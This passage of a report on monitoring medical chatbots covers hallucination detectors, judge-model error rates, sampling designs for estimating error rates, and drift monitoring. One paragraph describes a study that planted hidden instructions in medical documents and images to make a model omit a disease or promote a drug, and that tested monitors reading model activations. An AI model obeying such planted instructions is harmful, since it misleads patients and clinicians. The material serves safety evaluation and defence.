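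A model used as a judge can match human labels on most answers and still miss most hallucinations. For *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 answers from mental-health chatbots, of which 87 (2%) contained hallucinations. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. As judges, GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations, GPT-5 caught 15.4% and OpenAI's o3 caught 7.6%. No more than 15% of the flags from either GPT-5 or o3 were correct. Both models still had an overall accuracy of about 94%, because nearly all the answers had no hallucinations and the models did not flag most of those.

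The same judges caught a much larger share of omissions, 67% to 86%, but at least three in four of the flags from GPT-5 and o3 were false alarms.

Some of the apparent failures may be due to the labels. When people marked answers individually, licensed mental-health providers matched the final labels less closely than members of the general public did. It is also harder to decide whether a supportive remark counts as a hallucination than whether a drug exists, so these results probably understate how well judges would detect an invented dose.

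Hussain and colleagues got better results by having a language model score answers on narrower questions, such as how plausible the named entities were and how much the answer hedged. They fed the scores to a small statistical classifier, which detected 67.3% of hallucinations with a precision of 76.7%.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutation called KRAS G12C. When asked repeatedly what the drug targets, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes, incorrectly, G12D.

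Simply comparing the words would raise too many alarms, since a model can phrase one fact in many ways. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead:

1. Ask the model the same question, say, ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, p, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p.

With ten answers and base-10 logarithms, the score runs from 0, when all the answers mean the same thing, to 1, when they all differ in meaning. If seven answers share one meaning and three share another, the score is 0.27. For a long answer, the method first breaks the text into claims, writes questions that each individual claim would answer, and asks the model those questions.

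Studies usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, including biomedical questions.

A medical test gave a similar result. Jones, Penny-Dimri and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of more than 1,600 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology ten times (*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, 2025). Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and 0.97 on a subset of 105 questions that specialists marked by hand, even though the software had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of those 105 questions.

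In that subset, when all ten answers to a question agreed, they were still wrong about 10% of the time (apparently for two of 21 questions). Semantic entropy can't detect these errors. A model that learned an outdated dose may repeat it ten times, and the score will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say the method targets arbitrary errors and does not help with consistent ones.

In the mental-health study, SelfCheckGPT, another method based on repeated answers, caught 17.2% of hallucinations.

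### Reading the model's internal state

While a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns of activation tend to come before wrong answers. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open models answering medical exam and research questions. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. They used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written a word, so they could in principle warn of a bad answer before it appeared. But altering the activations associated with hallucination did not reliably make the models more accurate.

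Probes may not work on new kinds of questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed little better than chance outside the data they were trained on. A hospital would therefore have to test a probe on its own patients' questions. If the model is closed, only its developer could run a probe.

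A newer kind of monitor translates a model's activations into readable sentences. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted hidden instructions in medical documents and images to make a model leave out a disease or promote a drug. A judge model then read either the model's answers or the translated activations. In all eight conditions, it detected the manipulation more often from the activations than from the answers, with rates of 14% to 98% from the activations.

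Two physicians checked the judge's verdicts on 234 of the answers. They agreed with each other 93.6% of the time (kappa 0.78), but with the judge only about 82% of the time (kappa 0.36 and 0.26). The paper attributes the low kappas to how few answers anyone flagged, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the physicians reached 0.78 with each other on the same answers. The physicians assessed only the answers, so their verdicts do not show whether the translations were faithful to the activations.

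The study is weak evidence about whether monitors can detect ordinary fabrication. The monitor had a planted instruction to find, but a model that invents a test result may show no sign of doubt. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, like the one OpenAI used to count fabricated facts, can also miss fabrications for this reason.

### When errors are rare

Even a detector much better than these will mostly raise false alarms if the errors are rare enough. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million answers, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 with severe errors and 1% of the 999,000 without, or 9,990. About 7% of its 10,790 flags would be correct.

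| Severe errors | Flags per million answers | Real errors among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17,900 | 8,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,790 | 800 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,079 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,008 | 8 | 0.08% |

The number of flags hardly changes across the last three rows, although the number of severe errors falls a hundredfold. The flag count is therefore a poor measure of the error rate until someone corrects it for the detector's mistakes.

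A clinician spending two minutes on each of the 10,790 flags would need 360 hours to review them. Specificity would have to rise to 99.92%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half the flags to mark real errors when one answer in 1,000 contains an error.

If a detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it needs an AUROC of about 0.99 to catch 80% of wrong answers at 99% specificity. None of the published AUROCs comes close. At the same specificity, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 catches only about 9% of wrong answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.86 catches about 21%.

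The mental-health study's best-looking result, a classifier precision of 76.7%, seems to come from samples with about as many hallucinations as sound answers. If so, the classifier wrongly flags roughly 20% of sound answers. Hallucinations are much rarer among all 4,418 answers, so there it would flag about 59 real hallucinations and nearly 900 sound answers, a precision of about 6%.

### Shared blind spots

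A second detector could check every flagged answer. If it also had 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 640 real errors and about 100 false alarms would remain, so about 86% of the remaining flags would be real.

Detectors' mistakes are rarely independent. In the cardiology study, the second judge upheld 82% of the first checker's correct flags, but also 48% of its false ones. Both models came from OpenAI and read the same retrieved passages. At those rates, a second judge would cut the 10,790 flags to about 5,460, of which only 12% would be real hallucinations.

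The more dangerous case is a false claim that both models accept, because then nobody gets a warning. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same 4.2%.

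Using models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on general factual claims, using both written verdicts and probes that read the models' activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related. The models' mistakes were no more independent with probes than with written verdicts.

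In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test paired each false claim with a true one, so false claims were much more common than they would be in ordinary medical answers, and the figure does not apply directly to a chatbot.

Other research on general tasks has produced similar findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such decisions. This matters in medicine because OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed.

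A team can expose some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with two opposite claims, one at a time. In a medical version, these might be "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. But the test misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

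A guideline or drug reference is a more independent check because it did not come from a language model. However, the model that compares a claim with the text can still misread the text, as GPT-4.1-mini often did. For doses, an ordinary program that looks up the permitted range would avoid that problem if it could correctly extract the drug, the dose and the patient's details.

### Blocking an answer or flagging it for later

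A service can run a detector before the user sees the answer and block anything it flags, or deliver every answer and send the flagged ones to reviewers.

Blocking is the only option that protects the person who asked. In a million answers, the detector in the example would stop 800 severe errors and withhold 9,990 other answers, about 12 for every severe error stopped. That might be acceptable for preventing a fatal overdose if users got a clear referral to a pharmacist instead. If severe errors occurred once in 100,000 answers, the detector would withhold about 1,250 other answers for each one stopped, which is much harder to defend. Withholding advice can also do harm, as NOHARM's result for doing nothing suggests.

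The cutoff for blocking answers also has to be chosen carefully. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a test in which a model answered each question about a medical image 15 times, and questions were discarded if their entropy exceeded 0.6 or, in a stricter version, 0.3. If nine answers gave one finding and six gave another, the entropy would be 0.29 and the question would pass even the stricter filter. Generating the extra answers would also make users wait and cost the service money. A probe that uses the model's activations on the question would add almost no delay.

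Rewriting a flagged answer still gives the user a reply, but it can introduce new errors. In the cardiology study, the system rewrote refuted claims up to three times and corrected 38 of the 59 confirmed hallucinations. But the checker's false alarms led the system to rewrite correct claims, sometimes into wrong ones. The team found 49 real errors among the claims still disputed in the final answers, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of those errors (35%).

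The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this counts only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. The internist's review suggests that about 452 of the claims the checker accepted were also wrong, which would mean roughly one undetected error for every four answers.

Later review doesn't withhold any answers, and it gives clinicians time to check the evidence. It also needs less computing, because the service can run slow checks on a sample of answers instead of all of them. The main drawback is that a parent may have given the wrong dose hours before anyone reads the flag. Clinicians also have to be paid to read thousands of false alarms, and strangers read patients' private conversations. Ranking the flags reduces the work. In the cardiology study, 56% of claims flagged under all four search methods were real hallucinations, compared with 26%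 of those flagged under only one.

Blocking an answer makes most sense for a narrow set of dangerous statements that software can check with very few false alarms, such as a dose far above the maximum in a drug reference. A less certain flag, such as one a judge model raises about a diagnosis, is better sent to a reviewer. If the reviewer confirms the error, the service can warn the user and search its logs for other people who received the same answer.

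## Estimating the error rate from reviewed samples

A detector's flag count includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the detector missed, so it is not an error rate. To estimate the rate, the team has to choose a sample of answers that supports conclusions about the rest, and clinicians have to review it. The examples below continue the earlier one, in which a service gives a million answers, 1,000 of them contain a severe error, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10,790. In the first examples, clinicians are assumed to judge every answer correctly.

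### A simple random sample

The simplest method is to review a random sample of answers and divide the number of errors by the number of answers reviewed. If clinicians review 3,000 answers and find three severe errors, the estimated rate of severe errors is 0.1%, or 1,000 per million answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or about 200 to 2,900 per million. The interval is wide relative to the estimate because the clinicians found only three errors, and its relative width depends mainly on that count.

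Narrowing the margin to 20% either way would take about 96,000 reviews. At two minutes each, that is 3,200 hours of clinicians' time, nearly all of it spent reading correct answers.

Random selection is still essential. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what can be concluded from reviewed answers alone. Suppose a team reviews 4,000 of the million answers and finds 74 errors. If staff picked those answers because they looked suspicious, the true total could be anything from 74 to 996,074, because the reviewed answers don't show how many of the other 996,000 are wrong.

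### Correcting the flag count

If the team knows how often the detector is wrong, it can try to correct the flag count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 1.079%, so the true rate is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.10%. But this estimate is accurate only if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right. The table shows the estimates the team would get by assuming 99% when the real figure is slightly different.

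| Real specificity | Flags per million answers | Estimated error rate (true rate 0.10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.90% | 11,789 | 0.23% |
| 98.95% | 11,290 | 0.16% |
| 99.00% | 10,790 | 0.10% |
| 99.05% | 10,291 | 0.04% |
| 99.10% | 9,791 | −0.03% |

Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 152,000 reviews of sound answers, more than the random sample the correction was meant to replace. A wrong value for sensitivity affects the estimate much less. If the real sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would fall only to 0.09%.

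Two papers from outside medicine show how the formula can fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited AI systems that recommend products and films. The specificity for the film data came from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI agent that handled customers' transactions. The judge model flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the judge flags nothing, the formula can't give a rate above zero, however many errors people find.

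The same paper warns about mismatched units. Its sensitivity of about 20% was the share of defect patterns the judge caught, while its flagged rate was measured per conversation turn. A medical team would create the same mismatch if it measured sensitivity per claim and used it to correct a flag rate measured per answer.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is more precise than having people review the same number of answers. By their formula, a judge with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity improves precision only if the error rate is above about 1%, and severe medical errors should be much rarer than that.

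Using a model as a judge rarely saves human labels, even when errors are common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark, and only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many labels as random sampling. Most of those answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them.

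Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the error rate changes, as long as the judge's accuracy on sound answers and on wrong answers stays the same. A team could therefore measure the judge's accuracy once and reuse the result.

However, the judge's error rates may be different for a new model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of calibration labels for both models, the corrected estimate showed Gemma 3 as 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that reused old calibration labels after a model update could reject a better model for the same reason.

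### Reviewing flagged and unflagged answers separately

In a two-phase design, the detector first divides all the answers into flagged and unflagged. Clinicians then check a random sample from each group for errors, and the team multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size to estimate its number of errors.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,790 | 989,210 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
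| Severe errors found | 74 | 0 |
| Answers that each reviewed answer represents | 10.8 | 330 |
| Estimated severe errors | about 800 | 0 |
| 95% confidence interval | about 640 to 990 | 0 to about 990 |

The 7.4% error rate in the flagged sample gives a fairly precise estimate of about 800 errors in the flagged group of 10,790. The estimate for the unflagged group is much less precise. Its sample contained no errors, but by the rule of three, the group's error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would add almost 1,000 errors. A cautious range for the total is therefore 640 to just under 2,000.

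In this example the detector missed 200 errors, but a sample of 3,000 unflagged answers has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the sample contained one, the estimated total would rise by 330, to about 1,130.

The unflagged group accounts for about 90% of the variance in the estimate, so extra reviews should go to that group. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 270 errors. Another 1,000 reviews would lower it to about 240 if they covered unflagged answers, but only to about 265 if they covered flagged ones. Managers may resist reviewing more unflagged answers, because clinicians will find almost no errors in them, compared with 74 in every 1,000 flagged answers.

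Neyman allocation divides the reviews among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. For 4,000 reviews, this gives about 670 flagged answers and 3,330 unflagged ones, close to the split in the table. The calculation requires a rough error rate for each group, usually from a pilot. If the pilot finds no errors among unflagged answers, their estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule assigns them no reviews. The team should set a minimum number of unflagged reviews to prevent this.

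A continuous scale can also replace the two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The method is a form of importance sampling, in which a program is more likely to pick posts with many views or a high risk score. A small constant in the formula gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection, so that the team can find violations the risk score missed.

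Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts. A medical service should be cautious about doing the same, because false alarms can outnumber real errors when those errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, that threshold would be one false alarm per 10,000 sound answers.

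### Combining the judge's labels with the clinicians'

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge model's verdicts on all the answers with clinicians' verdicts on a random few. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, express it in a form that amounts to this:

estimated rate = judge's flagged rate − (false alarms − missed errors) ÷ answers reviewed

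Suppose clinicians review 4,000 answers picked at random from the million and find that the judge wrongly flagged 40 and missed one error. The judge therefore overcounted by 39 in 4,000, or 0.975%. Subtracting this from the flagged rate of 1.079% gives an error rate of 0.104%, or about 1,040 errors in the million.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less useful. If the judge is no better than chance, its weight falls to zero and the estimate becomes the error rate the clinicians found in their sample. Fiedler found that this made PPI++ more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak, although PPI++ also gave distorted results in the biology comparison.

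Applying the standard variance formulas to the example shows how the methods compare when clinicians review 4,000 answers.

| Method | Standard error (true total 1,000 errors) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 2,005 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 1,590 |
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | about 500 |
| PPI++ | about 485 |
| Two-phase design | about 270 |

Prediction-powered inference is more precise here than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' proof for large samples. But both are worse than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms outnumber the true errors ten to one. PPI++ avoids that problem by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.07, so it gets very little from the judge. The two-phase design does better with the same flags because it uses them to decide which answers clinicians read.

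Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the outcome is common. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used it to measure how often an online shop's top search results were relevant. Adding a judge's labels to 30 human ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human labels would have. A medical service could expect a similar benefit when counting omissions or minor inaccuracies.

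The two approaches can be combined. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the method within separate groups and gives the judge a different weight in each. If the groups are "flagged" and "unflagged", the judge's verdict is the same for every answer in a group, so it adds no information there. A second judge could still help if it caught some of the errors the first one missed.

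### Risk, language and user group

A low overall error rate can hide a dangerously high rate for one kind of question. In the earlier example, the model gets one in 20 children's doses wrong in Tagalog. If 1,000 of the million answers were of this kind, the 50 errors would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, and a random sample of 3,000 answers would include about three from this group. If the team instead reserves 300 reviews for the group, it can expect to find 15 errors.

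Stratified sampling means dividing answers into groups and sampling from each one. For a medical service, the most useful divisions are clinical risk (such as whether an answer involves doses, pregnancy or emergency symptoms), language, and whether the user is a clinician or a member of the public. Each group's error rate is weighted by its share of all answers, so reviewing extra answers in Tagalog, for example, doesn't distort the overall rate.

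A team can't review enough samples to estimate the error rate separately for every combination of language and specialty. Giving 300 reviews to each of the 1,274 combinations that OpenAI's physicians cover would take about 382,000 reviews, and finding no errors in a combination would only put its error rate below about 1%. It makes more sense to estimate rates separately for a few groups in which errors are likely or especially harmful, and to combine the rest.

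Groups too small for their own sample can still appear in the results. Dobi and colleagues record details such as country and content age for every sampled post, so one daily sample can provide rates for many groups. The smaller groups will have wide confidence intervals, which the team should publish alongside the rates.

### Several answers from one user

People often ask a chatbot the same question several times, and the answers may share a mistake. Shared mistakes do not bias a random sample of answers, and at a very large service few sampled answers will come from the same person. Shared mistakes matter more when the team samples whole conversations or users, as Stanford did when it reviewed a tenth of ChatEHR's conversations.

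Suppose the 3,000 unflagged answers come from 300 users with ten answers each, and the correlation between one user's answers is 0.5. The formula for clustered results gives an effective sample of about 545 answers. If reviewers found no errors, the upper bound on errors in the unflagged group would be about 5,400 instead of 990.

One remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to reviews of scientific papers, where comments on the same paper tend to resemble each other. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of results as their interval. Each time, they also varied the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70 in their calibration data) and specificity (91 of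 94), so the interval included uncertainty about the judge. A team monitoring a medical model would resample users instead of papers.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that clinicians make no mistakes. If they wrongly labeled one sound answer in 1,000 a severe error, they would report about three false errors in the sample of 3,000 unflagged answers. Each would count for 330, so together they would add almost 1,000 to the estimate, making it roughly double the true total.

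A second clinician, without knowing the first clinician's verdicts, should check every error found among the unflagged answers and a random share of the answers the first clinician passed as sound. Checking only the reported errors would make the estimated error rate too low, because it would remove false alarms without finding the errors the first clinician missed.

Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged answers mixed in one unmarked queue, so that they don't know which ones the detector flagged. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people toward agreeing with it. In a medical review, the same bias could make the detector look more accurate than it is, since clinicians might accept unflagged answers without checking them closely.

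In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models. Panels generally had five or fewer reviewers, and common weaknesses included subjective judgements and measures that differed between studies. Assigning answers at random at least prevents one unusually strict reviewer from receiving all the answers in one language or specialty.

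### Published review programmes

One of the best-documented reviews comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to warn clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

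A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits, and two physicians independently rated 1,387 of them (about a quarter). The raters did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. They had training, regular question sessions and an agreed example of each score. Because they rated the clinicians' care rather than the tool's statements, the results do not provide a hallucination rate. A monitoring team could still use the same procedure to review a model's answers.

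The study also shows why a judge model can't simply replace the physician reviewers. The physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1's ratings of visits from the same study showed a 22% reduction.

Penda had earlier audited the tool's own output in 100 randomly selected cases from the first version. Its quality team rated 99 of them (one had too little documentation) and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of outputs could still have been unsafe. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits, and Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so the audit could not rule out about 18 unsafe outputs a day.

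At Stanford, Shah and colleagues sampled ChatEHR's summaries before and after its full release. In the July 2025 pilot, an automated checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary across 447 summaries, compared with 2.33 after release. The paper's main results give no confidence interval for either figure, so readers can't tell whether the small fall reflects a real improvement. These counts include errors of every severity, and neither programme has published a rate of severe errors in answers to clinical questions.

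### What a published rate must state

Under Fiedler's checklist for estimates that rely on judge models, researchers should report whether they corrected the judge's raw verdicts, how they calibrated the judge, and its sensitivity and specificity. They should also give a confidence interval for the final estimate and state which sources of uncertainty it includes. When comparing two models, they should report whether the judge assessed both equally well.

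A medical service needs to add the case definition, the denominator and details of the clinical review. For the two-phase example, a report that readers can check might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Severe errors, with a link to the full case definition |
| Denominator | One million answers to members of the public in March |
| System | Versions of the model, prompt and detector |
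| Sampling | 1,000 of 10,790 flagged answers and 3,000 of 989,210 unflagged answers, chosen at random within each group |
| Errors found | 74 flagged and none unflagged |
| Reviewers | Number and specialties, what they knew about the flags, how many answers two people reviewed, and how often they agreed |
| Estimate | About 800 severe errors, with a range of 640 to just under 2,000 |
| What the range leaves out | Mistakes by reviewers |
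| Groups | Separate rates and intervals for high-risk topics, languages and types of user |

An outsider could recalculate the estimate from these figures, which nobody could do with Pieces Technologies' advertised rate of less than 1 per 100,000. A company that has reviewed only flagged answers can still publish a useful estimate if it says that 800 is an estimate of the errors the detector caught, not of all errors.

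## Noticing changes and clusters of errors

An error rate measured in March may be wrong by April because the model, the guidelines or the users have changed. A monitoring team has to watch for a rising rate and for a single false statement that reaches many people without changing the rate. Either would be a signal, which is a pattern in the monitoring data that suggests a new or increased risk and should be investigated.

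### Why the rate moves

The most obvious cause of a change in errors is a new model. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 15,555 health conversations that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had with ChatGPT. A judge model rated about one in five as high-risk. In all four countries, the high-risk share was higher for GPT-5.1 than for any earlier main model, though it fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the judge rated 19.0% of the GPT-5 conversations and 27.8% of the GPT-5.1 conversations as high-risk.

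These ratings cover unsafe advice of every kind, including missing referrals, so they are not hallucination rates. People may also have asked GPT-5.1 harder questions. But the results are a good reason not to assume that an update makes a service safer.

*Testing the Black Box* (2026) warns that developers of health chatbots may change system prompts, safety filters and how they route questions between models without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a study of political questions, seems to have detected such a change. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave August. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer and its scores differed.

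Outside auditors can misread even an announced change. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two GPT versions through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that most researchers use. In ChatGPT, the share of answers that asked the user for more information fell from 76% with GPT-5.3 to 52% with GPT-5.4. Through the programming interface, it rose from 54% to 77%. An auditor using that interface would have reported the opposite of what ChatGPT users experienced. The medical content differed much less. GPT-5.4 was also running with web search and longer reasoning, so the model version was not the only thing that changed.

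A tool that looks up documents can also change when someone adds or removes a source. A new guideline can make an answer wrong even if the system stays the same. Updating the model can then make it abandon answers that are still valid. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that make this error and models that keep outdated answers. In one test case, a revised liver cancer guideline redefined who was at high risk but left the next step unchanged for patients with a clear ultrasound and a normal blood marker. After a guideline revision, a team should therefore test questions whose answers have changed alongside similar ones whose answers have not. New drugs need their own questions because the model may have learned little about them.

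New kinds of user can also change the rate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge rated 40% to 48% of conversations about managing a condition as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information. Suppose the rate is 40% for questions about managing a condition and 10% for all others. If questions about managing a condition grow from 15% to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises from 14.5% to 19% with no change in the model. Calculating each month's rate with the same fixed mix of questions removes this effect.

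### Whether older monitoring methods carry over

Hospitals already monitor predictors that do a single task, such as estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same methods do not apply directly to language models. A sepsis model learns from a defined group of patients, and its accuracy declines as the hospital's patients diverge from that group. A language model learns from a huge and often undisclosed body of text and is not trained for one clinical task or population. The hospital therefore has no original patient group to compare its own patients with, and no reason to assume that accuracy will inevitably decline.

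Kellogg and colleagues also want hospitals to group tasks that rely on the same capability, such as summarizing. In their hypothetical example, three summarizing tools each sometimes leave out information, and a hospital would have to combine the counts to see that this happens when the input is too long.

Many of the statistical methods for monitoring medical predictors also work for language models, even when the training data isn't available as a baseline. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for predictors and expressly excludes language models. The scheme compares two periods to see whether the inputs have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a set margin. A chatbot team can compare April with March in the same way. The harder problem is finding out which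 answers were wrong. A hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient developed sepsis, but a clinician has to judge each chatbot answer.

Grouping by capability helps when tools share a fault. Suppose three tools normally make two errors a month each, and now make four each. One tool would make four or more errors by chance about 14% of the time, but the three together would make 12 or more only 2% of the time. If instead one tool makes eight errors and the others still make two each, the total is again 12, but that tool's own count is much stronger evidence than the total because it would make eight or more errors by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

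A hospital needs to count errors both overall and by topic. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fault confined to one topic in non-medical data. Monitoring the pooled scores never detected the fault, while monitoring each topic separately could detect it with the same number of expensive checks.

### How many answers it takes to see a rise

Suppose a service's severe error rate has long been 1 per 1,000 and the team wants to know whether it has doubled. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of answers to review is approximately:

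n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives about 8,000 answers, which would contain about eight severe errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The team would raise the alarm at about 13 severe errors.

| Rise in the severe error rate | Answers to review | Clinicians' time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 per 100 | 800 | 27 hours |
| 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 8,000 | 270 hours |
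| 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 | 29,000 | 950 hours |
| 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 800,000 | 27,000 hours |

The table's figures apply only if the team knows the old rate exactly. If the team also has to estimate that rate from a sample, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 takes about 18,500 answers from before the change and 18,500 from after it. Two-phase sampling reduces the work, but the last row would still require more than most hospitals could do.

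A rise in a detector's flag count can give early warning. With the detector in the earlier example, if severe errors doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 per million answers, the number of flags would rise from 10,790 to 11,580. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 200, so the team could notice the rise before a clinician had read any of the answers. However, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.92% would add about as many flags. If severe errors doubled from 10 to 20 per million, the count would rise by only eight.

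The team therefore has to check whether the detector itself has changed, especially if it is another company's model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three AI scribes in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Li proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already labeled. Because the answers and labels stay the same, a shift in the scores means the judge has changed. In tests on general text, this method detected an unannounced new version of the judge in all 60 runs. Fixed answers can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of question, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review new answers.

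### Checking every week

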